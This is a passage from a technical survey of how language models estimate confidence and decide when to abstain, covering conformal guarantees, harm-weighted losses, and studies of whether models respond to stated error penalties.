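Miscalibration does more harm as the stakes rise. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, and abstaining scores 0. With L = 9, the system should answer only when its chance of being right is above 0.9. If it assigns 0.95 confidence to answers that are right only 80% of the time, it expects to gain 0.5 points per answer (0.95 × 10 − 9) but loses 1.0 point on average (0.80 × 10 − 9). With L = 1, the same overconfidence does no harm, because answering still gains 0.6 points on average.

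A target error rate cannot replace a threshold on each answer, because the target applies to an average. If half of a system's answers are 99% likely to be right and the other half are 81% likely, the average is 90%, which meets a 10% error target. But at L = 9, each answer in the weaker half loses 0.9 points on average, so the system would do better to withhold all of them.

### Where the confidence comes from

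The signal that takes the least computation is the probability the model assigned to the tokens of its own answer. Multiplying these probabilities penalises longer answers, since ten tokens at 0.95 each give 0.60, while two give 0.90. Averaging over tokens reduces this penalty, but *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) points out that token probabilities also mix uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about meaning, as in the earlier example of "Paris".

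Another option is to show the model its answer and ask whether it is true. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced this measure and called the probability of the reply "True" P(True). *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) describes two ways to obtain it: reading the token probability directly, or asking repeatedly and counting how often the model replies "True". Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, asks in a fresh chat, with the two options in both orders, and warns that the result is not a probability of being correct until it is recalibrated on labelled questions. P(True) can also be worse than stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), the confidence that Gemini 2.5 Flash stated in words had an AUROC of 0.81 on questions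 about tables, while its P(True) had an AUROC of 0.51, where 0.5 is chance.

Any chatbot can be asked to state its confidence as a percentage, but the result depends heavily on how the request is worded. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested five small Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba. Asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, the models gave 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases. When they could pass instead of answering and an error cost 2 points (L = 2), they passed on 27% of these high-confidence cases, even though answering is worthwhile above 67% confidence at that penalty. The models' numerical confidence was also only weakly related to their choice among five verbal labels, with a rank correlation of 0.13.

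Stated confidence scores are also coarse. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that even two models trained to report their confidence gave only 15 and 22 usable cut-offs in mathematics. That is enough to choose between thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75, but perhaps not between 0.98 and 0.99, where high-stakes users need finer distinctions.

A system can estimate its uncertainty without asking the model how confident it is, by sampling several answers and measuring how far they agree. Semantic entropy refines this by grouping answers that entail each other, even if they are worded differently, and computing the entropy of the groups. If seven of ten samples say Paris, two Lyon and one Marseille, the entropy is 0.80 nats. It is zero if all ten say Paris and 2.30 if all ten name different cities. The method can wrongly indicate uncertainty on longer replies. Wang and Holmes observe that a model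 may give the same answer each time but support it with different facts, so that few replies entail one another. They suggest measuring uncertainty by the lowest expected loss the system could achieve, which ignores differences that don't matter for the task. With a loss function based on harm, the same measure would show which questions are dangerous to answer.

Like the Bayes risk, semantic entropy is zero when every sample repeats the same misconception. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that semantic entropy detects only confabulations, the subset of hallucinations that vary from one sample to the next.

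Finally, developers with access to a model's internal activations can train a probe, a small classifier that uses them to predict whether an answer is reliable. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) cites probes that estimate semantic entropy from a single pass through the model, which avoids the need to sample several answers. However, it is hard to tell what a probe has learned. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's samples would disagree. In 9 of 11 tests on factual questions, the probe at the first layer where it worked did no better than a classifier given only the words of the question. The probe may have learned which topics are hard, which would not help it detect an unusual error on an easy topic.

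### How well the signals work

Ghosh and colleagues compared three signals on the same 842 questions, 28% of which the models answered correctly. A signal with higher resolution is better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better.

| Signal | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
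| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated confidence | **0.037** | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.070 | **0.064** | **0.147** |

Stated confidence has the lowest calibration error of the three but is the least useful. After recalibration, it stayed close to the average accuracy, and in nine of ten combinations of model and task it never exceeded 0.50. In those nine, a system with a threshold of 0.75 would never have answered. If average accuracy is 28%, a system that states 28% every time has perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.202, but it has no resolution, meaning its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

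Stronger models' samples can also agree on a wrong answer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples from three OpenAI models released in 2025, with 50 samples for each question in each run. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of gpt-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. At L = 3, trusting these answers would lose an average of 0.92 points per answer. The smaller gpt-4.1-mini, when told to reason step by step, was wrong in 28% of its high-agreement cases. In a separate comparison of agreement, stated confidence and P(True) on 50 questions, Ding found that no method was clearly best. Some Claude models also chose the same wrong answers as the GPT models more often than chance would predict, which supports the earlier worry that combining models doesn't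 remove shared misconceptions.

Results for newer models are better but uneven. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 leading models on 200 questions. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103, and two models beat the human tester. Several others did worse than a baseline that guesses at random and reports its confidence accurately. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones.

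In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), the AUROC of stated confidence ranged from 0.58 to 0.94 across four models and several kinds of task. Confidence ranked attempts well on AppWorld, where an AI agent carries out everyday tasks in simulated apps. Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded in 80.5% of attempts there, and withholding the least confident 10% raised the success rate among the rest to 89.2%. The maximum possible was 89.4%, so nearly every withheld attempt was a failure. A developer cannot assume the same result on another task and has to measure it.

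### Conformal guarantees

Conformal prediction uses questions with known answers to turn any confidence score, however poor, into a guarantee. Suppose a developer has 99 of these calibration questions and wants the system to produce a set of candidate answers that contains the right one 90% of the time.

1. For each calibration question, compute how poorly the right answer scores, for example one minus its probability.
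2. Sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. In general, for n questions and a tolerated failure rate α, this is number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. For a new question, keep every candidate whose result is no higher than the cut-off.

If the new question comes from the same source as the others, its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it falls within the first 90 with at least 90% probability. A poor confidence score makes the sets larger, but the guarantee still holds.

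Conformal risk control extends the method to the average of any bounded loss that can only fall as the rule becomes stricter, as *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) explains. For abstention, the loss can be 1 when the system gives a wrong answer and 0 when it answers correctly or abstains. The developer computes the average loss on the calibration questions at each cut-off, and chooses the most permissive cut-off for which

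(n × average loss + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where B is the largest possible loss, here 1. With 99 questions and α = 5%, the rule allows at most four wrong answers.

This limits wrong answers as a share of all questions asked. A system that answers only a fifth of the questions could meet the 5% limit and still get a quarter of its answers wrong. Selective risk would show this, but it doesn't meet the condition on the loss because it can rise when the rule becomes stricter. In the ten-question example, withholding the seventh answer raises it from 14% to 17%. A related method called Learn Then Test avoids this problem by running a statistical test on each cut-off. According to *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), a study of abstention in medical questions, researchers have applied such guarantees to several language tasks, and Yadkori and colleagues used them in 2024 for abstention based on agreement among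 samples.

### Deleting doubtful claims from a long answer

In 2024, Mohri and Hashimoto proposed splitting a long answer into separate claims and deleting the doubtful ones. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) summarises this method.

1. Split each calibration answer into claims, give each claim a confidence score, and check which claims are true.
2. For each answer, record the highest score that any false claim received. A cut-off at that score would have removed every false claim.
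3. Sort these scores and pick one by the same counting rule as before.
4. In a new answer, delete every claim that does not score above the cut-off.

Suppose there are nine calibration answers, and their highest-scoring false claims have scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40, 0.45, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. If the developer wants 80% of answers to be free of false claims, the cut-off is the eighth score, 0.70. For 90%, it is the ninth, 0.90. For 95%, it would be the tenth, but there are only nine scores, so the system has to delete every claim.

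Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, tested claim deletion on systems that search Wikipedia before they answer. They used OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and set a target of 95% of answers containing only supported claims. At least one claim survived in 51% of answers on TriviaQA, 36% on HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts, and 17% on Natural Questions. Among the surviving answers on Natural Questions, 89% contained only supported claims, up from 65% without deletion. The method can still meet its 95% target when 83% of answers are empty, as they were on Natural Questions, because it counts empty answers as fully supported, which brings the total to about 98%.

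Part of this severity comes from having only 30 calibration questions in each test, so that a 95% target set the cut-off at the highest-scoring unsupported claim among all 30. The score was also crude, since it measured how closely a claim resembled the retrieved passages. With a larger calibration set and a better score, the system might keep more claims. The labels may also be unreliable, because the models themselves labeled the claims as supported or unsupported.

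Deleting claims works better for a biography than for an argument, where a later step may depend on one that the filter removed. *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a remedy by Rubin-Toles and colleagues (2025), who arrange the claims in a graph of dependencies and apply the guarantee to whole chains of reasoning. The remaining claims may also read badly. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) warns that asking a language model to rewrite them as smooth prose can bring back false claims after the check. It proposes changing which answers the model is likely to produce, so that no repair is necessary.

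### What the guarantee covers

All these guarantees apply to the average over questions like those in the calibration set, not to any particular answer. Suppose 10% of the questions a system receives are about drug interactions. The system could get half of those wrong and everything else right, and still meet a 5% limit on errors.

A developer can calibrate each group of questions separately, as *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) does. The limit then applies within each group, but a small group gets a very cautious cut-off. The paper acknowledges that a valid filter can leave too little to be useful. Rare and dangerous questions are the most likely to form a small group.

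The guarantee also no longer holds when new questions differ from the calibration set. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) lists differently phrased questions and a change in the underlying model among the possible causes. A company that replaces its model with a newer version would have to calibrate again.

By default, these guarantees also count every error the same, however much harm it does.

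### Weighting errors by harm

The loss in conformal risk control can be any bounded number, so it can reflect harm. *CHOIR* (2026), a study of road accidents, uses the method to limit the expected loss from leaving the true injury level out of a prediction, with larger losses for worse injuries. *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction* (2026) designs a loss for an interactive diagnosis system that weights each overlooked disease by its severity. Keeping a dangerous alternative on the list of possible diagnoses therefore lowers the loss, even if the leading diagnosis stays the same.

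Conformal risk control needs a lot of calibration data when the largest possible loss, B, is large. Even if the system made no errors in calibration, B/(n + 1) cannot exceed the limit on average loss, where n is the number of calibration questions. If the worst error has a loss of 1,000 and the developer wants an average loss of at most 0.5, the developer needs at least 1,999 calibration questions.

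Weighting questions by harm can also change how many a system can answer. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) sorts questions about medical images into three levels of harm, with weights of 1, 3 and 9. These weights roughly halved the share of the weighted workload that a system could answer within a 20% error limit on the SLAKE dataset, but slightly raised it on GMAI-MMBench. The effect presumably depends on whether a model errs mainly on the high-harm questions. These figures assume a perfect choice of cut-off and carry no guarantee.

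Abdaljalil and colleagues use a rule for deciding whether evidence supports or refutes a scientific claim that can weight some errors more heavily than others, but they weight all errors equally in their experiments. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims with evidence, withholding the least confident 20% of verdicts lowered the error rate from about 60% to about 50% with each of six language models. On PubMedQA, which has questions about biomedical abstracts, the same step raised the error rate with every model, for example from 62.5% to 66.3% with Mistral Large, whereas withholding verdicts at random would have left it about the same. The researchers conclude that when to abstain matters more than which model to use, but that holds only if the confidence score tends to rank correct answers above wrong ones.

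Some systems can't abstain. A filter that screens messages to a chatbot has to allow or block each one, and allowing a harmful message is usually the worse error. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) studies such decisions with models that return a score instead of text. It sets a risk budget, the largest tolerable share of harmful messages among those allowed. The system blocks any message it can't allow within this budget, but tries to block as few harmless messages as possible.

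They compared three ways to choose the cut-off, using 47 combinations of model and dataset and risk budgets from 5% to 50%. The first treats the scores as probabilities, so with a 5% budget it allows any message that scores below 0.05. The second picks the cut-off that blocks the fewest harmless messages while keeping the observed risk on calibration data within the budget. The third, Learn Then Test, goes through a list of cut-offs in a fixed order and calculates, for each, how likely so few harmful messages would be if the true risk were at the budget. It stops when that probability exceeds 10%.

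| Method | Over budget on test data | Average excess (percentage points) | No usable cut-off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust the scores | 42.0% | 7.09 | 11% |
| Best on calibration data | 51.7% | 1.17 | 26% |
| Learn Then Test | 7.8% | 0.10 | 46% |

The second method goes over budget about half the time because it leaves no margin for chance. Learn Then Test leaves a margin, but it often cannot certify any cut-off, and the system then has to block everything. At the 5% budget, it certified a cut-off in only 10 of 47 cases. Certification at that budget requires at least 45 allowed messages, none of them harmful, and a 1% budget would require 230.

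Messoudi and Mansar also show why a good calibration score for a whole dataset gives little assurance about the messages a system allows. The true risk among allowed messages equals their average score plus the average amount by which those scores understate the risk, so errors elsewhere on the scale don't affect it. In a test on filtering programming documents, fine-tuning a small model called Kev raised its calibration error from 0.05 to 0.16 but also raised its AUROC from 0.60 to 0.81. Only the fine-tuned version obtained a certificate at the 15% budget.

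Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, combine a loss table set by experts with a separate limit on severe errors. They worked with medical image classifiers, not language models. Their method penalizes actions that would be harmful in a severe case, in proportion to the probability that the case is severe. On chest X-rays from the COVID-19 pandemic, the share of abnormal cases in which the system recommended no action fell from 4.68% to 0.54%, but the average loss by the experts' table tripled, from 0.39 to 1.18. The original policy is better by that measure, so a separate limit makes sense only if the table understates the worst errors or if people want to rule them out whatever the average loss.

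Li and Yu's method could not certify a severe-error rate below 5% for squamous-cell carcinoma, even though the system made no severe errors on the 42 calibration cases of that cancer in their skin-cancer data. Because they were testing many policies at once, the upper bound on the true error rate was 21.6%. Even a single test at 95% confidence would have given a bound of 6.9%, and it would have needed 59 cases without a severe error to get below 5%.

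## Whether current models become more cautious when told that errors cost more

Applying a threshold outside the model takes a confidence score, labelled data and somebody to maintain the code. A much simpler method would be to state the penalty in the prompt, such as nine points for a wrong answer, and let the model decide whether to answer. Users could then adapt one system to their own stakes by changing a sentence. Seven studies from 2025 and 2026 tested whether models respond to a stated penalty. Some found that abstention barely changes as the penalty rises, and others found that it clearly increases. Most found that models answer far too often when penalties are high.

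Moon lists what a model needs in order to follow a stated threshold, and each requirement can fail separately. The model may not treat "I don't know" as a permitted reply, in which case a change of wording can make abstention available. It may have a poor estimate of its chance of being right, which better calibration can improve. Or it may have a usable estimate but fail to compare it with the threshold, in which case a few lines of code can make the comparison.

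### Exam questions and bare gambles

In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash. The four-option questions came from medical licensing exams (MedQA), a test of 57 subjects (MMLU) and a graduate-level science set (GPQA). The researchers told the models how many points they would get for a correct answer, an error and a refusal, asked them for the highest possible score, and let them refuse by answering N.

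In one condition, Wu and colleagues gave models 0 points for a correct answer or a refusal and deducted a point for an error, so answering could never score higher than refusing, however confident the model was. The models still refused only 6 to 42% of GPQA questions. Wu and colleagues then kept the payoffs but replaced the questions with a gamble in which the models could pick one of four boxes at random or decline. Across 100 differently worded versions of the gamble, the models declined 93 to 99% of the time. They evidently understood the payoffs, but mostly did not act on them when they also had a question to answer.

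Stating the stakes helped a little when the payoffs were less extreme. The table gives the six models' average score on GPQA, where refusing every question scores 0 and answering every question correctly scores 1.

| Prompt | L = 8 | L = 4 | L = 1/8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payoffs not mentioned | −3.66 | −1.59 | 0.41 |
| Payoffs stated | −3.47 | −1.52 | 0.40 |
| Payoffs stated, task split into separate prompts | −1.31 | −0.94 | 0.36 |

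The split version uses one prompt to get an answer, a second to get the model's confidence in it, and a third to get the decision, given that confidence and the payoffs. This raised GPT-4o's score at L = 8 from −3.21 to −0.05. Listing the same steps in a single prompt gave an average of −3.43, only slightly better than stating the payoffs alone.

Splitting the task slightly lowered scores at L = 1/8. At that penalty, answering gains points on average whenever the chance of being right exceeds 11%. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so every refusal loses points on average. The models' outputs sometimes took into account the size of a possible loss but not its probability. One sampled output with L = 8 gave a confidence of 95% and said the potential loss outweighed the gain, although answering had an expected value of 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55.

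### Penalties from 0.1 to 100

Wang and colleagues ran a similar test, RiskEval, on ten newer models from OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. They varied L from 0.1 to 100, which raises the threshold from 9% to 99%. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions that most models at the time answered badly.

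The models abstained at nearly the same rate across the whole range of penalties. Their stated confidence also stayed flat, as it should, because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. Telling them to use this confidence when deciding whether to answer changed almost nothing.

Wang and colleagues then decided for the models, keeping an answer only if its stated confidence reached L/(1 + L). The table shows the scores of five of the ten models on HLE, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. The scores are rescaled so that the largest penalties don't dominate, and refusing every question again scores 0.

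| Model | Average stated confidence | Score with own decisions | Score with outside threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.67 | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.51 | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking mode | 0.76 | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-Next, thinking mode | 0.94 | −0.79 | −0.37 |

All ten models scored higher with the outside threshold, but none scored above 0. At these penalties the threshold is at least 91%. A model with an average confidence of 51% seldom reaches that, so much of the gain probably came from withholding nearly every answer. The result is good evidence that the models answered even when they could report low confidence, but weaker evidence that their stated confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

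The models also failed in different ways. Only 26% of GPT-5 mini's decisions matched what its stated confidence implied, so its main problem was failing to act on that confidence. Qwen3-Next's decisions matched its confidence about half the time, but that confidence exceeded its accuracy by roughly 80 percentage points, so applying an outside threshold to it can't help much.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that models responded even less to penalties for wrong answers. They tested eleven frontier models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, on questions from GSM8K, MedQA and GPQA, with error penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong.

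The harm from rarely abstaining depends on L, the penalty for a wrong answer. A model that answers every question and gets 10% wrong breaks even at L = 9. At L = 5 it still gains 0.4 points per question, so rarely abstaining is defensible. At L = 25 it loses 1.6 points per question, and at L = 100 it loses 9.1.

Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that a prompt cannot override training that rewards any answer over none, and that models can learn to abstain only if training penalises errors. Their results support this for the prompts they used, but the general claim is too strong, because other prompts have greatly changed how often models abstain.

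### Stating the scoring rule in the test

Kalai and colleagues propose putting the penalty for errors into the tests developers already use to judge models. They call a question "open rubric" if it states how correct answers, errors and abstentions will be scored. When the scoring rule is hidden, a model can behave sensibly and still lose points because its level of caution doesn't match the rule. Under an open rubric, the same model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. They prefer this to creating more hallucination tests because developers focus mostly on a few headline benchmarks.

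In February 2026 they tried it on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The prompts offered partial credit of t for abstaining, with t set to 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. All four models abstained more as t rose. The table gives their scores at L = 1. The last column shows their scores with the safeguard described earlier, in which the system abstains if two answers from the same model disagree.

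| Model | Penalty not stated | Penalty stated | Penalty stated, with safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the penalty helped every model, but at the higher penalties of L = 3 and L = 9, all four still scored below 0 without the safeguard, so each would have done better by never answering. A score below 0 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right at L = 3, and fewer than 90% at L = 9. Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence, but the models could instead have failed to apply the threshold, and a negative score alone is consistent with either explanation.

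The experiment better supports using open rubrics to choose between systems. When the test hid the rule and counted only accuracy, the safeguard lowered every model's score. When the test stated the rule, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty, including L = 0, where the system picks the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. Open rubrics would therefore give a developer who follows headline scores a reason to adopt the safeguard.

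Stating the scoring rule also reversed the ranking of two older OpenAI models on SimpleQA. Given only the question, GPT-5 mini declined to answer 63% of questions and got 16.0% right, while o4-mini almost always answered and got 20.6% right. When the prompt said that only correct answers earned credit and told the models to guess if unsure, GPT-5 mini declined 1.5% and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%.

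GPT-5 mini can therefore change its behaviour a lot in response to a sentence about scoring. But that sentence also explicitly told it to guess, and following an instruction to guess or abstain is easier than working out from a penalty which to do.

### Naming abstention and raising the threshold

Moon separated these two effects. Twelve checkpoints (versions saved at different stages of training) of four small open models answered 500 short factual questions under the open-rubric wording of Kalai and colleagues. The models were OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In half the conditions, the prompt also contained the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives the average abstention rate.

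| Prompt | No scoring rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of t = 0.75, adding one line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase in t made the models slightly less cautious, lowering abstention by 5.5 points.

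Abstention had little room to rise from 93%, so Moon also looked at four other models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, that abstained on only 38 to 66% of questions with the line present. Their abstention rose by at most 3.4 points.

A model that declines a question at one threshold should also decline it at any higher one. Without the extra line, the checkpoints broke this rule on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one of them broke it on 40%. Random variation in the decisions could cause these violations, as could the stated threshold changing the model's estimate of its chance of being right, but a fixed estimate could not.

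When the prompt included the line, the decisions were more consistent but needlessly cautious. The final version of OLMo 3 declined 483 of the 500 questions at t = 0.5. When a different prompt forced it to answer, it got 32% of those right.

Other changes of wording also affected abstention more than the threshold did. At t = 0.75, the abstention rate was 24% when the rule was stated as penalty points, 35% and 10% with two paraphrases of that rule, and 9% with a request for brevity. It was 55% with a sentence that permitted abstention but gave no threshold. Wording could even cancel the effect of training. After Moon trained OLMo 3 to abstain according to stated thresholds, the model answered about 1% of questions at t = 0.75, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words." raised this to more than 93%.

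These are small models, but a larger one behaved similarly. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 mini 14,267 factual questions from PopQA, many about obscure subjects. A correct answer earned 1 point and an error lost 1. Every version of the prompt allowed "I don't know", and some gave points for it. If abstaining earns g points, answering has the higher expected score when the chance of being right is above (1 + g)/2.

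| Reward for "I don't know" | Threshold | Questions answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.5 | 85% |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 69% |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 69% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 68% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 65% |

Introducing a small reward for abstaining lowered the share of questions answered by 16 percentage points, and quadrupling the reward lowered it by only 4 more. Moon concludes that the presence of a reward matters more than its size.

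GPT-5 mini responded even less to the penalty for errors. When "I don't know" earns 0.4 points, raising the penalty from 1 to 100 raises the confidence needed to justify answering from 70% to 99.4%, but the share of the model's answers that were wrong stayed at about 42%. In another version, "I don't know" earned 40 points and a correct answer only 1, so answering was always a mistake. The model became more cautious but still answered 68% of the questions it would have got right. The models in Wu and colleagues' study similarly kept answering when doing so could never be worthwhile.

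Multiplying all the payoffs by 10, 100 or 1,000 also changed little. Here that is correct, because multiplying every cost by the same positive number doesn't change which decision is best, as Elkan noted.

Zong and colleagues had more success with five general principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. With payoffs unchanged and "I don't know" earning 0.4 points, the principles lowered the share of questions answered from 69% to 56%, and the share of those answers that were wrong from 42% to 36%. The model then averaged 0.34 points per question, still less than the 0.40 it would have earned by answering "I don't know" every time.

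A plain instruction to say "I don't know" when unsure had very different effects on different models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini answered 29%, and Llama 3 8B answered 0.2%. Anyone writing such a prompt therefore has to test it on each model.

### Whether confidence affects the decision

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* that a model's confidence affects whether it answers, so a model that ignores the threshold probably isn't doing so because its confidence has no effect on that decision. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, which they had converted to multiple choice with four options.

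They first asked each question without offering abstention, and took the recalibrated probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. GPT-4o got 63.7% right. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining and a warning that it was "better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them and got 69.1% of the rest right. The confidence measured beforehand predicted which questions it would decline much better than did the question's difficulty, its topic or how easily a search could find relevant text.

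Researchers altered the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B to test whether confidence causes abstention. They computed the average difference in activations between high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted it while the model worked on new questions. The abstention rate ranged from 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

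The intervention clearly controls abstention, but it may not work purely through confidence. Kumaran and colleagues defined high confidence by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so the direction they added may partly represent a readiness to abstain.

In their last experiment they stated a threshold, from 0 to 100% in steps of 10. The models were to answer if their confidence was above it and otherwise to choose an option that asked an all-knowing adviser for help. Abstention rose with the threshold. For GPT-4o, confidence and threshold had about equally strong effects, but the cut-off was in the wrong place. A fitted curve puts the point at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain at

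threshold ≈ 1.8 × confidence − 98

with both in per cent. A model that followed the instruction would reach this point when the two are equal. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o was already undecided at a threshold of 46%, and at 60% confidence it was undecided at about 10%.

Moon notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions when the threshold was 10%. A blind guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right, so the model should have answered every question. Wang and colleagues found the opposite error. The offer of perfect advice may explain some of the unnecessary abstention, since a model gives up less by declining when it can ask an infallible adviser than when it has to leave the user without an answer.

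Moon tested checkpoints in a setting where they didn't have to estimate anything. For 50 questions, Moon showed a checkpoint its own earlier answer, stated the probability that this answer was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain at a stated threshold. On Moon's measure, a model scores 1 if it follows the threshold and 0 if it ignores it. The twelve checkpoints averaged 0.037.

Poor confidence estimates cannot fully explain this result, because the prompt supplied the probability. It was not a perfect test, though, because Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave their own assessment of the answer about as much weight as the number in the prompt. When Moon left out the question and answer and posed the choice in the abstract, the average rose to 0.18. Wu and colleagues found a larger difference in the same direction between exam questions and gambles.

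Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Microsoft's Phi-4, did better with the supplied probability, scoring 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold t from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. A model can therefore do well at applying a threshold to a supplied probability and still not apply it to its own answers.

### Applying the threshold from outside

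A program can compare a model's confidence with the threshold if the model doesn't do so itself. Moon took each checkpoint's P(True) for its own answer, recalibrated it using questions with known answers, and kept the answer only if the recalibrated value exceeded t. The table compares this method with the models' own decisions when the prompt contained the "I abstain" line. A correct answer scores 1, an error 0, and an abstention t. The gain is the average score minus t, which is what a model would score by always abstaining.

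| Threshold t | Answered: own decision | Answered: outside threshold | Gain: own decision | Gain: outside threshold | Gain: perfect selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 0.025 | 0.092 | 0.237 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.119 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | −0.005 | 0.001 | 0.047 |

The outside threshold makes the system more cautious as t rises because fewer probabilities exceed a higher cut-off. At t = 0.5, it is clearly better than leaving the decision to the model. At 0.75, the difference is too small to be certain, and at 0.9, neither method does much better than never answering. Perfect selection, which answers exactly the questions the model would get right, would do far better, so the main obstacle at high thresholds is that the confidence signal doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones well enough.

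Moon recalibrated the system using the correct answers to the test questions, always leaving out the answer to the question being decided. When the recalibration instead used TriviaQA, whose questions are easier, the system answered 29% of PopQA questions at t = 0.75 and scored worse than if it had never answered. High-stakes users are likely to have this problem, because the questions they care about most are often unlike those in a public test.

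An outside rule is also not always better than the model at choosing which questions to answer. Zong and colleagues compared their full prompt, in which the model decides for itself, with ranking the questions by the model's stated confidence and answering the same share of them from the top. For GPT-5 mini, the ranking did slightly better, with 32% of answers wrong compared with 36% under the full prompt. For Llama 3 8B, the model's own decisions did better, with 52% wrong compared with 57% under the ranking. The clear advantage of an outside threshold is that it lets the user control how often the system answers.

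### Why the studies disagree

The studies differed in what they asked, how they described the stakes and which models they tested.

| Study | Models | Questions | Thresholds | Change in abstention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | Ten, including GPT-5 mini | Expert-level, science, mathematics | 0.09 to 0.99 | Nearly none |
| Mohamadi and colleagues | Eleven, including Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mathematics, medicine, science | 0.5 to 0.99 | Nearly none |
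| Kalai and colleagues | Four frontier models | Short factual | 0 to 0.9 | Rose in all four |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Four, including GPT-4o | Factual, multiple choice | 0 to 1 | Rose |
| Zong and colleagues | GPT-5 mini | Short factual | 0.5 to 0.9 | From 15% to 35%, mostly at the first step |
| Moon | Small open models | Short factual | 0.5 to 0.9 | None or a slight fall |

The need for arithmetic may explain some of this, but probably little. When a prompt states a penalty of 3, the model has to calculate that the threshold is 75%, while the prompts of Kalai and colleagues and of Kumaran and colleagues gave the percentage directly. However, the two wordings performed similarly in the small comparison by Kalai and colleagues mentioned earlier, and in Moon's study the abstention rate was 24% with the penalty wording and 20% with the percentage wording.

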